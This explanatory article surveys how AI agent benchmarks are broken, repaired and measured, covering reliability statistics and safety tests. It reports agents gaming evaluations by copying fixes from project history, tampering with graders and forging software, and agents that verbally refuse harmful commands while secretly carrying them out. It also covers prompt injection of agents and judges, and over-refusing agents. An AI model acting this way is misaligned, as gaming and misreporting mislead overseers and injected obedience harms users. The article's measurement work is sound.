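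According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models had also copied their fixes from the projects' version history, and the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for that reason. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, released in September 2026, blocked websites that host code, hid test material from the agents and revised 102 tasks. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that with the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while only 15 failures became passes.

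Dan and colleagues published their own, more thorough repair in October. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on it, and the team changed 391 of the 731 tasks and dropped 89. Those tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, but this figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because for 223 of the tasks the only specific change was to the grading files. Whenever the engineers rewrote an instruction after a confirmed fault, a colleague who had never seen the original task or its solution wrote code from the new text alone. The team kept the new wording only if that code passed the hidden tests.

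In one task, agents were instructed to fall back on the name of an application's folder, `Sample.app`, but the test required `Sample`. No system had solved it. After the engineers added the missing detail, all five systems they tried solved it. Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remain.

Benchmark maintainers disagree about what to do when an instruction and a test conflict. Dan and colleagues edit the instruction or drop the task, because loosening a test changes what the benchmark measures. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports such a conflict in 16 of the 28 tasks revised in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. Its maintainers more often edit the test instead, so that it accepts any correct solution, because telling the agent what the grader expects gives away part of the answer. That objection is strong only when the missing detail is part of the problem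 rather than an arbitrary name.

Even the repaired SWE-bench Pro can pass code that doesn't properly fix the issue. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a model to write such code for 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version, and the model's code passed the tests on 23 of them. The score of 99.4% therefore shows that the agent passed the tests on nearly every task, but it may have fixed fewer of the bugs.

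### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a weakness in the evaluation instead of doing the task. It differs from contamination, where the model reproduces an answer from its training data, and from a genuine but incorrect attempt that passes a weak test.

These can be hard to tell apart in practice. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, had model judges read 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. A pass counted as a violation only if the record showed a specific way of bypassing the task, a deliberate choice to use it, and a real or intended effect on the grade. If the judges could not show all three, they could still call the pass "unearned", for instance when an agent claimed to have read facts that were not on the page it had opened.

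On the original SWE-bench Pro tasks that all the compared models passed, the violation rate rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it was 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-6 Astra. Most violations involved reading the solution in the project's history.

Luo, Luu and colleagues decline to credit the newest models with better behaviour, because the runs came from different set-ups and some may have given the agent less access to the history or the internet. Their check on the judges was also small. Two authors labelled 39 runs and agreed in 34 cases on whether the pass was legitimate.

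In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) controlled the conditions better by giving 13 models the same tasks, each with a shortcut available. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took a shortcut, DeepSeek-V3 took one in 0.6% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero did in 13.9%. The two DeepSeek models have the same architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero had much more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Their later training also differed in other ways, so this does not prove that reinforcement learning caused the gap. Simple changes to the environment, such as removing files that agents had no reason to read, cut the rate of shortcut use by 88% without lowering the success rate. All these models are now old, but the results suggest that both training and test design affect how often agents take shortcuts.

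### Looking for flaws before agents find them

Reading finished runs reveals a flaw only after some agent has used it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack to search in advance. It is a coding agent that maps how a benchmark runs and grades its tasks, scans for known kinds of flaw, and then tries to get the highest possible score without solving anything. Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight classes:

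| Class of flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect grading |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs code or commands that the agent supplied |
| Prompt injection of the judge | Text in the agent's work sways a model that grades it |
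| Weak string matching | The right words earn credit without the right work |
| Gaps in evaluation logic | The grader checks something easier than the task |
| Trust in untrusted output | The grader relies on results that the agent could have altered |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access it doesn't need, such as an open internet connection |

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and reached a near-perfect score on nine of them. Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task. A flaw that affects every task matters far more, because one exploit is enough to get the full score.

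Wang and colleagues next had a second coding agent patch each benchmark. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but when BenchJack searched again, it found new ones, and the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. The others had faults in their basic design that a patch can't fix, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process. On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share from nearly 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

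Zero here means that BenchJack could find nothing more, but a better attacker might still find something. For example, Rajan used Claude Sonnet 4 to get SWE-bench Verified to accept code that behaved differently from the real fix on 22% of 49 tasks, and the figure rose to 58% with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. Even a benchmark that nobody can cheat may be inaccurate, because it may reject good work.

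### Every run in OWE-Bench

BenchJack tries to cheat, so its results show what cheating is possible but not how often agents cheat when someone gives them a job. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often they do. The benchmark, published in November, has 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database. Fourteen models tried each task eight times. Language models then read all 2,912 runs for signs of cheating, and people checked every case that the team counted as cheating.

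Cole and colleagues found attempts to cheat in 38 runs (1.3%). Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate, at 5.3%. Some agents tried to tamper with the grader, but this never raised a score, because the grader ran separately with its own clean copy of the checking code. Eight attempts of other kinds earned some credit. The researchers set those scores to zero, which lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points and changed no rankings.

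Different counting methods partly explain the gap between 1.3% here and 73% for Fable 5 on SWE-bench Pro. Luo, Luu and colleagues looked only at tasks that the models had passed, and counted a task if any passing attempt on it broke the rules. Cole and colleagues had also removed many opportunities to cheat, which they found before release by telling agents to cheat on every task, sometimes giving them the grader's source code. The 1.3% may be a little low, because hand checks of flagged runs can't reveal cheating attempts that the model reviewers missed.

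A larger problem than cheating in OWE-Bench was that agents' finished work scored higher on the example cases they were given than on the hidden cases used for grading. On the tasks where Cole and colleagues could compare the two, the gap was 18 points. It was still 12 points without two tasks whose hidden cases were deliberately drawn from a different setting. A benchmark that graded agents on the cases they could see would have reported the higher scores.

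### What each remedy leaves open

An isolated grader takes only the finished work and checks it in a clean environment. Dan and colleagues saw agents forge a piece of software they could not download. The agents' work passed in the environment they had altered but failed in the clean one. Isolation can't help if the forgery is inside the submitted work, the tests are weak, or the model memorized the fix during training.

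Testers also have to keep the answers out of the agent's reach, and blocking one way to reach them may not be enough. In one of the repairs that Luo, Luu and colleagues studied, the maintainers removed a hidden test from the project's history, and a replay of the old exploit failed. But another copy remained, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. The researchers therefore recommend running fresh agents after every repair and reading the new runs that pass.

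Private tasks are the most direct answer to contamination, and OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately. But outsiders can't inspect them. Independent audits were able to find many of the faults in τ-bench and SWE-bench because the tasks were public. Other benchmarks, such as SWE-bench-Live, keep adding recent issues that models are less likely to have seen. Adding new issues doesn't prevent faulty tests, because the issues come with tests that programmers wrote to check one particular fix.

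Reading transcripts can uncover both cheating and unfair failures. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) used two models to judge whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault in failed τ-bench airline runs, giving them the transcript, policy and answer key. But a model that remembers a solution may just reproduce it, leaving a transcript that looks like quick, competent work. Models used as reviewers also make mistakes. When Rajan asked a model whether a new test would block a known exploit, 38% of the answers he could check by running the code were wrong, even after he discarded tests that rejected the correct fix.

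The easiest remedy is to run a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing or one that lists every possible answer, and publish its score next to the others as a baseline. If 20 of the shop's 100 test requests should end in a refusal, a silent agent will score 20%. The tester can then require a refund agent to look up the order and explain the refusal before it gets credit. A low baseline does not rule out more active cheating, though. The do-nothing agent in *Veritas* failed all 33 of the Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks that were in working order, yet Rajan's attacker beat the tests on 2 of 62 tasks in version 4.1.

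## Consistency across repeated and altered runs

An agent that passes a well-designed test once may fail it the next time, or fail when a customer uses different words or a tool responds slowly. One run of each task can't show how often this happens. Testers therefore run each task several times, both unchanged and with alterations such as a reworded request or a broken tool.

### pass@k and pass^k

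Two measures summarise repeated attempts at a task. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. pass@k suits a programmer who can test five suggested fixes and keep one that works. pass^k suits the refund agent, because each customer gets one attempt and the shop can't throw away the bad ones.

If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$ and pass^k is $p^k$. Testers don't know $p$, so they run the task $n$ times, count $c$ successes, and estimate:

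$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k \approx \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The second formula gives the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded. If the agent succeeds in 8 runs out of 10, there are 252 ways to choose five runs, and 56 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 0.22. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that raising the observed success rate to the fifth power, which here gives $0.8^5 = 0.33$, overestimates pass^5 on average because it in effect counts the same run more than once.

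For a whole benchmark, testers make the estimate for each task and then average over the tasks. Working from the overall success rate instead can give a badly wrong answer. For example, two refund agents might each handle 80% of 100 test requests correctly, but one always succeeds on the same 80 requests and always fails on the other 20, while the other has an 80% chance of success on every request.

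| | Same 80 requests every time | 80% chance on every request |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@8 | 0.80 | above 0.99 |
| pass^8 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

The shop can work with the first agent by finding out what the 20 requests have in common and sending such requests to a person. It can't do this with the second agent, which may fail any customer.

Agents solve some tasks on every run and others only on some runs. From ten runs per task on SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues estimated that one agent, built on the open model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. For a stronger agent, built on Devstral-2, the corresponding figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent using Anthropic's Sonnet model passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in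 five runs, but only 12 on all five.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Both measures cover only success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures that cover more of what an operator cares about. The Princeton group organized them under four headings (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

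Outcome consistency measures whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way. If the agent's success rate on a task is $\hat p$, the task scores $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, and the agent's outcome consistency is the average score over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every attempt ends the same way and 0 if half of them succeed.

For the agent that always solves the same 80 requests, $\hat p$ is either 0 or 1 on each request, so every request scores 1 and the average is 1.0. The other agent has a long-run success rate of 0.8 on every request, which gives a score of $(0.6)^2 = 0.36$. An agent that always fails also scores 1.0, so the measure only makes sense alongside the success rate. The measure also overstates consistency when there are few runs. With five runs per request, the second agent would score 0.49 on average, because some requests would succeed all five times by chance.

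Trajectory consistency measures how similar the paths of different runs are, in two ways. The first compares how often each type of action occurs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between two distributions. The second compares the order of actions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. Suppose the refund agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, pays and reports back. In another run it reverses the first two steps, which breaks the shop's first rule. The action frequencies are identical, so the frequency score is 1, but two of the four positions differ, so the order score is 0.5.

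Agents that act differently from run to run may also be less reliable. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment on a question-answering benchmark in which agents took between 2.0 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions per ten runs, and the inconsistent ones were more likely to fail.

Resource consistency covers cost, time and the number of calls. For each resource, testers divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean. They then average these ratios and raise $e$ to the negative of that average. If cost is the only resource measured, and handling a refund costs 10 cents on average with a standard deviation of 5 cents, the score is $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$.

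Each of the three robustness measures is the success rate under altered conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. One covers faults such as timeouts, another covers interface changes such as renamed fields or new date formats, and the third covers paraphrased requests.

In tests of predictability, the agent states how confident it is in its work. Calibration measures how closely that confidence matches its success rate, so a perfectly calibrated agent is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. An agent that reports 80% confidence in every refund and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated but discriminates poorly, because its confidence doesn't help the shop decide which refunds to check. The Brier score, which reflects both measures,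 is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. This agent scores 0.84. One with the same success rate that reported 95% on its successes and 30% on its failures would score 0.98.

The safety measures are the share of tasks with no rule violation and the severity of any violations, weighted 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster. If 4 runs in 100 contain a violation, three of low severity and one of high, multiplying frequency by average severity gives a risk of 0.0175. The combined safety score is then above 0.98, even though the high-severity violation may have been the emptying of a customer's account.

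### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require web browsing and files, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that remained after errors in that benchmark were corrected. Each agent attempted every unchanged task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. GPT-4o then rewrote each request in five ways, using typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments like those in real messages. In further runs, the researchers changed field names and data formats, or injected a fault into each tool call with probability 0.2. Agents rated their own confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing, and GPT-4o judged violations from the transcripts.

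Over those two years, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. Agents were much more consistent in the kinds of action they chose than in the order they took them. Their resource use also varied a good deal, especially on GAIA.

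Most models scored close to the maximum for robustness to faults and changed interfaces, but they were less robust to paraphrases. Most leading models handled paraphrases well on τ-bench, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA, perhaps because a slightly different reading of an open question can lead to a different search. Some of the loss may also come from paraphrases that change the meaning of the task. One published example, which uses a different paraphrasing style from the main experiment, changes three checked bags to three bags, which could change an airline's fee.

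Calibration improved clearly in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, though from a low base, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. Keeping only the runs in which an agent was most confident raised the success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. For most models, this worked no better than picking runs at random, so a shop could not have used their confidence to decide which refunds a person should check.

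Recent models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was a wrong amount in a charge or refund.

Faulty tests distort these measures too. Nearly all agents scored worse on predictability and safety when the analysis was repeated on the uncorrected τ-bench tasks, because an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident when the answer key wrongly marks it as a failure.

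Rabanser and colleagues list several limits of their work. They used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold each, and relied on a model to judge safety. Other researchers could reasonably choose different measures and weights. Running agents at temperature zero may also make them look more reliable than they are at the settings that give the best accuracy. All 15 models now have stronger successors, so the overall pattern in the results matters more than how the models ranked.

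### Faults that do not go away

The high scores for fault robustness deserve less weight than the other results. In the published procedure, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail with probability $0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.105$, so an error reaches the agent on only about 2% of its calls. The experiment shows that agents can cope with occasional errors, but it is a fairly mild test.

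Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built a harsher test. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The researchers collected 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes from 1,774 public projects that supply such tools, and had a model classify the failures. They then placed a program between the agent and its tools that injects faults in the same proportions. It can return an error, delay a reply, never reply, or alter the content, for example by swapping a word or turning text into a number. A fault may occur once, come and go, or persist for the rest of the run, as 91% do in this mix.

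In one study, agents built on two open-weight OpenAI models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, attempted 25 tasks in three scaffolds. The average score for task completion fell from 8.08 out of 10 without faults to 3.23 with them. The larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one. It also finished fewer runs (91.1% against 95.6%), though the difference could be due to chance.

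The 60% fall overstates how badly the agents coped. If the order database is permanently down, no agent can complete the refund, and it can only tell the customer and escalate. People also tend to report faults that persist, so the mix of faults is probably harsher than in daily operation. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this by calling it a stress profile. Their results still show that, for the two models they tested, a bigger model is not a substitute for error handling in the scaffold.

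The method comes from chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a running service to see whether the rest keeps working. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the practice to Netflix and combines it with repeated runs and altered requests. For the refund agent, a tester could make the order lookup fail once, and the agent should retry. If the lookup keeps failing, the agent should escalate. The tester could also have the payment tool issue the refund but time out before confirming it. The agent should then check whether the refund went through before trying again, and a grader can detect a duplicate refund by counting payments.

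### Whether capability is enough

The need to measure consistency may be temporary, because an agent that always succeeds is automatically consistent. An agent with a 99% chance of success on every request has a pass^8 of 0.92 and an outcome consistency of 0.96. Of the two coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues compared, the stronger one's score also fell much less than the weaker one's when they had to succeed five times in a row.

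Rabanser and colleagues accept that the argument holds for a perfectly accurate agent, but reply that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder tasks as agents improve. Until agents are perfectly accurate, two with the same accuracy can differ in how predictable their failures are. An agent may also score highly on a benchmark's original wording but much worse on a paraphrase, and even a perfect score on the original would not reveal this.

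Their reply is convincing for an agent that acts without supervision. An agent that handles 10,000 refunds a month for a shop with 99% accuracy still gets about 100 wrong, and it matters a great deal whether those errors come from one recognisable kind of request. For a coding assistant whose work a programmer reviews, an unpredictable failure is mostly an annoyance. For brainstorming, consistency is a defect, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving it out of the score there.

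### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose the refund agent completes 300 test runs without paying anyone who failed the identity check. The true rate of such payments need not be zero. If it were $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs would be $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still give a clean record at least 5% of the time is therefore

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If 300 runs produce no violations, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 1%. For $n$ clean runs, the limit is approximately $3/n$, so a claim of less than one violation in a thousand runs takes about 3,000 clean runs. A single violation in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

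Small tests with a few failures are just as easy to over-read. If 2 of 25 runs contain a violation, the observed rate is 8%, but the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 25%. This is the Wilson interval, which for an observed rate $\hat p$ is

$$\frac{2n\hat p + z^2 \pm z\sqrt{z^2 + 4n\hat p(1-\hat p)}}{2(n+z^2)}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, would put the lower end at minus 2.6%, which is impossible. When there are no violations, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that 25 clean runs are enough to show the agent never commits one.

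Comparing two agents also takes repeated runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many complete runs of a 500-task benchmark each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With the typical variation they saw, detecting a gap of five percentage points takes 2 runs per agent, a gap of two points takes 9, and a gap of one point takes 36. Many announced improvements are two or three points and are based on one run.

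These limits hold only for requests like the ones in the test. If none of the 300 requests came from an impostor, a clean record is almost no evidence of how the agent handles impostors. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend accelerated testing, an old engineering technique that concentrates runs on the conditions where failures are most likely or most severe. A tester would find problems sooner this way, but could not report the resulting failure rate as the one ordinary customers will see.

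Pan and colleagues also warn against counting failures without recording exposure, meaning how much work the system did. Ten wrong refunds would be a serious problem in a thousand but an excellent result in ten million. Failures in the field may also cluster, in which case intervals that assume independence are too narrow. In their analysis of how often Waymo's test cars left autonomous mode in 2017–2019, a slight improvement over time was no longer distinguishable from noise once they allowed for clustering.

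### Why steps do not count as runs

Tool calls within a run depend on each other, because an agent chooses each step from a context that contains all its earlier ones. If it misreads the return window at the start of a run, every later decision in that run may be wrong for the same reason. Ten runs of 30 calls therefore don't supply 300 separate trials. In the worst case, the calls in each run are either all right or all wrong, and the 300 calls amount to ten trials. Ten trials without a violation only put the violation rate below 26%.

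Bjarnason and colleagues show how early two runs of the same agent can diverge. On a task from the Django project, the runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one planned to "search for" a piece of code and the other to "check" the source. The first looked in a single file and eventually inserted its fix in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, studied the code more carefully and solved the task.

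For the same reason, a tester can't calculate a run's reliability by multiplying the reliabilities of its steps. Fifty independent steps at 99% each would give $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. The true figure may be lower if one mistake makes the next more likely, or higher if the agent notices and repairs its mistakes. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that over 23,392 runs, reliability fell more than proportionally as task complexity, which includes length, increased. It names accumulated errors and corrupted intermediate results among the causes. Testers therefore have to run long tasks, because results on short ones are a poor guide to them.

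### Variation from tasks, runs and judges

Repeating tasks uses up money that could pay for new ones. Milletarì and Kundu work out what each buys. Suppose a tester draws $M$ tasks from the kind of work the agent will do and runs each $N$ times. The variance of the average score is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{MN}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{task}}$ measures how much the agent's chance of success differs between tasks, and $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ how much results vary between runs of one task. More runs shrink only the second term. For the agent that always solves the same 80 requests, all the variance lies between tasks, so with 100 requests the standard error is 4 points however often the tester repeats them. For the agent with an 80% chance on everything, eight runs of each request bring the standard error down from 4 points to 1.4. After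 a single run of each request, nobody could tell the two agents apart.

Treating repeated runs of a task as new tasks makes a score look far more precise than it is. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu got a standard error of 7.3 points with the correct method and 2.5 points when they counted the 400 runs as separate results.

For the Sonnet agent in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, the variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs. The share that reflects real differences, here 78%, is the intraclass correlation. If it is $\rho$ for one run, then the average of $k$ runs has a reliability of

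$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the Spearman-Brown formula to decide how many runs are enough to separate one agent configuration from another. If a single run has a reliability of 0.78, five runs raise it to 0.95. If a single run has a reliability of 0.3, reaching 0.8 takes ten runs. Testers have to measure single-run reliability for each benchmark and agent, since *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) found that stability varies with task difficulty and model ability.

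Adding more tasks and runs does not remove all variation. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks. Rankings of complete agents, each a model in a particular scaffold, had reliability scores of 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Rankings of the models alone scored only 0.15 to 0.84, because some models do better in one scaffold and some in another. Unlimited similar tasks would have raised the scores for model rankings by at most about 0.10. A shop choosing a finished agent can therefore trust such a leaderboard much more than a shop that plans to put the winning model into its own scaffold.

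Using a model as a judge adds another source of variance, because one judge may be stricter than another, and a judge's strictness affects every run it grades. Averaging over more tasks doesn't reduce this variance. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that on MT-Bench, a set of chat tests, individual grades varied most between scenarios. But once averaging had reduced the other sources of variance, differences between judges made up over 94% of the variance in the final benchmark score. Using several judges reduces the effect of these differences, and grading with a program that checks the database avoids it.

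A judge's strictness cancels out of a comparison between two agents only if the judge is equally strict with both. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that the error of an unchanged judge varied with the agent it was grading. On τ-bench, one judge confidently ranked the worse of two agents higher. Correcting a judge with error rates measured on an earlier agent was sometimes worse than leaving it uncorrected. A shop that changes its refund agent therefore needs people to label some of the new agent's runs before it trusts the old judge's comparison.

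## Safety tests: harmful requests, hostile content and accidents

A refund agent can do harm in three ways. A customer may make a harmful request, such as asking for a refund from a stolen account. A stranger may plant an instruction in text that the agent reads while serving an honest customer, such as an order note that says to send refunds to another card. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The agent may also cause harm by accident, for example by emailing one customer's address to another with the same name.

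Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, used the same three threats when institutes from eight countries and the European Commission tested agents together. The right behaviour differs for each:

| Threat | Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | The user asks for something harmful | The agent refuses | The agent does any part of it |
| Hostile content | The user's task is honest, but a tool returns text with a planted instruction | The planted instruction has no effect | The agent obeys it, even in part, or refuses the honest task |
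| Accident | The user's task is honest, but it lacks a detail or hides a risk | The agent finishes without harm or asks about the detail | The agent causes harm, refuses, or can't work the tools |

An agent that refuses everything would get full marks on the first test and fail the other two.

Engineers distinguish functional safety, which is protection against faults and mistakes, from security, which is protection against opponents. The difference affects what a test result means. If situation $s$ arises with probability $P(s)$ and the agent causes harm in it with probability $f(s)$, the accident rate is an average:

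$$R_{\text{accident}} = \sum_s P(s)\,f(s)$$

An attacker doesn't take situations as they come. If attack $a$ succeeds with probability $g(a)$, an attacker who can find the best one succeeds at the rate

$$R_{\text{attack}} = \max_a g(a)$$

Suppose an agent ignores 999 wordings of a planted order note and always obeys the thousandth. If the wordings turned up at random, the agent would fail 0.1% of the time, but an attacker who has found the thousandth wording succeeds every time. The limits on rare events from the previous section therefore work for accidents if the test tasks resemble real ones. A clean record against a list of attacks is much weaker evidence about attacks that are not on the list.

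### Requests for harm

AgentHarm, released in 2024, was an early benchmark for harmful requests. It gives an agent harmful tasks and simulated tools, so an agent that complies does no real harm. Graders check whether the agent refuses and, if it doesn't, how much of the task it completes. Completion matters because a model that agrees to commit fraud but can't work the tools is less dangerous than one that finishes the job. The talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* criticises AgentHarm and similar benchmarks for using a fixed list of behaviours and attacks that don't adapt to the agent.

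Developers now publish the results of their own tests in documents called system cards. Anthropic tests whether models will help with malicious coding, malicious computer use and influence operations. In September 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, while still helping with legitimate security work. Checking for that help is essential, because a developer can raise a model's refusal rate by making it refuse more of everything.

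A refusal rate also depends on the safeguards used with a model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A tester who measured refusals on one could not assume the same result for the other.

### What an agent reports and what it did

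Many safety tests grade the agent's messages or tool calls. In *LITMUS*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also checked what happened to the computer. They ran OpenClaw on a real Linux system and gave it 117 harmful instructions, such as shutting down a login service or sending a secret token to an unknown mailbox. Six disguised versions of each instruction bring the benchmark to 819 tests.

In each test, a language model plays the user and answers yes if the agent asks whether the user is sure. A second model runs commands to record the state of the machine. One judge reads the instruction and the agent's final reply, and decides whether the agent reported doing what the user asked. Another judge uses the state of the machine to decide whether the agent actually did it. Another model restores the machine before the next test.

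Let $n_{11}$ be the number of runs in which the agent reported doing the task and did it, $n_{10}$ the number in which it only reported doing it, and $n_{01}$ the number in which it did the task without reporting that it had. With $n$ runs in all, Zhang and colleagues calculate an attack success rate and a rate of mismatch between words and actions:

$$\text{attack success} = \frac{n_{11}+n_{01}}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{mismatch} = \frac{n_{10}+n_{01}}{n}$$

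The results for the 117 undisguised instructions, in percent, include a repeat of the experiment on a second agent platform called Hermes:

| Model | Attack success, OpenClaw | Mismatch, OpenClaw | Done but not reported, OpenClaw | Attack success, Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 71.5 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 75.5 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 69.8 | 9.1 | 3.7 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 58.1 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 34.5 |
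| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.0 | 8.9 | 2.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 55.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 76.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.6 | 8.1 | 3.2 | 46.7 |

All six models now have stronger successors, so the differences between the platforms are a more lasting result than the models' individual scores. GPT-5.3-Codex carried out far fewer harmful instructions on Hermes than on OpenClaw, while Qwen carried out far more. A safety score, like a capability score, therefore applies to the combination of a model and a scaffold.

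Attack success here depends partly on which instructions the researchers chose. An administrator can have good reasons to shut down a service on their own machine, and the simulated user confirms the request whenever the agent checks. Some agents that complied may have made a reasonable guess about an ambiguous request.

The mismatch figures are less certain than the attack success figures. Zhang and colleagues describe the runs in the fourth column as verbal refusals followed by secret execution. But their first judge also records "not reported" when an agent agrees to a task and doesn't confirm that it finished, so some of these runs may be incomplete reports rather than refusals. People who relabelled 351 runs found the first judge wrong in 4.0% and the second in 2.0%. Errors of that size could account for much of an 8 to 10% mismatch. Still, the published examples include real cases in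 which an agent did the damage and then refused in words, and a grader who read only the conversation would have passed them.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a simple defence, instructing the agent to write down the concrete effect of each request before acting and to refuse if the effect was harmful. Attack success on OpenClaw fell from 71.5% to 18.2% for DeepSeek-v3.2, and from 40.6% to 10.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers tested the defence only on harmful instructions, so the results don't show how many ordinary administrative tasks the agent would now refuse.

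### Instructions hidden in content

For prompt injection, AgentDojo set the pattern in 2024. It consists of 97 ordinary tasks for an agent with tools, and the tester can plant an instruction in what a tool returns. As the company TinyFish notes, AgentDojo has three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share that it completes when there is a planted instruction.
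- Attack success is the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

A tester needs to measure attack success rate, benign utility and utility under attack. An agent that never issues refunds has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, which would show up as low benign utility. An agent that stops work whenever it finds a suspicious order note also has an attack success rate of zero, and its benign utility is normal, but anyone who can write an order note can block a customer's refund. Of the three measures, only utility under attack would show this problem.

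A low attack success rate can also result from an agent's weakness. WASP, an earlier benchmark of web agents cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that some attacks failed because the agent could not carry them out, which it called "security through incompetence". In tests by Seah and colleagues, agents sometimes copied a planted instruction out of a web page or a profile as plain text, without treating it as an instruction. A more capable agent might have obeyed it, so a tester should repeat injection tests when the shop upgrades its model, even if the old model passed.

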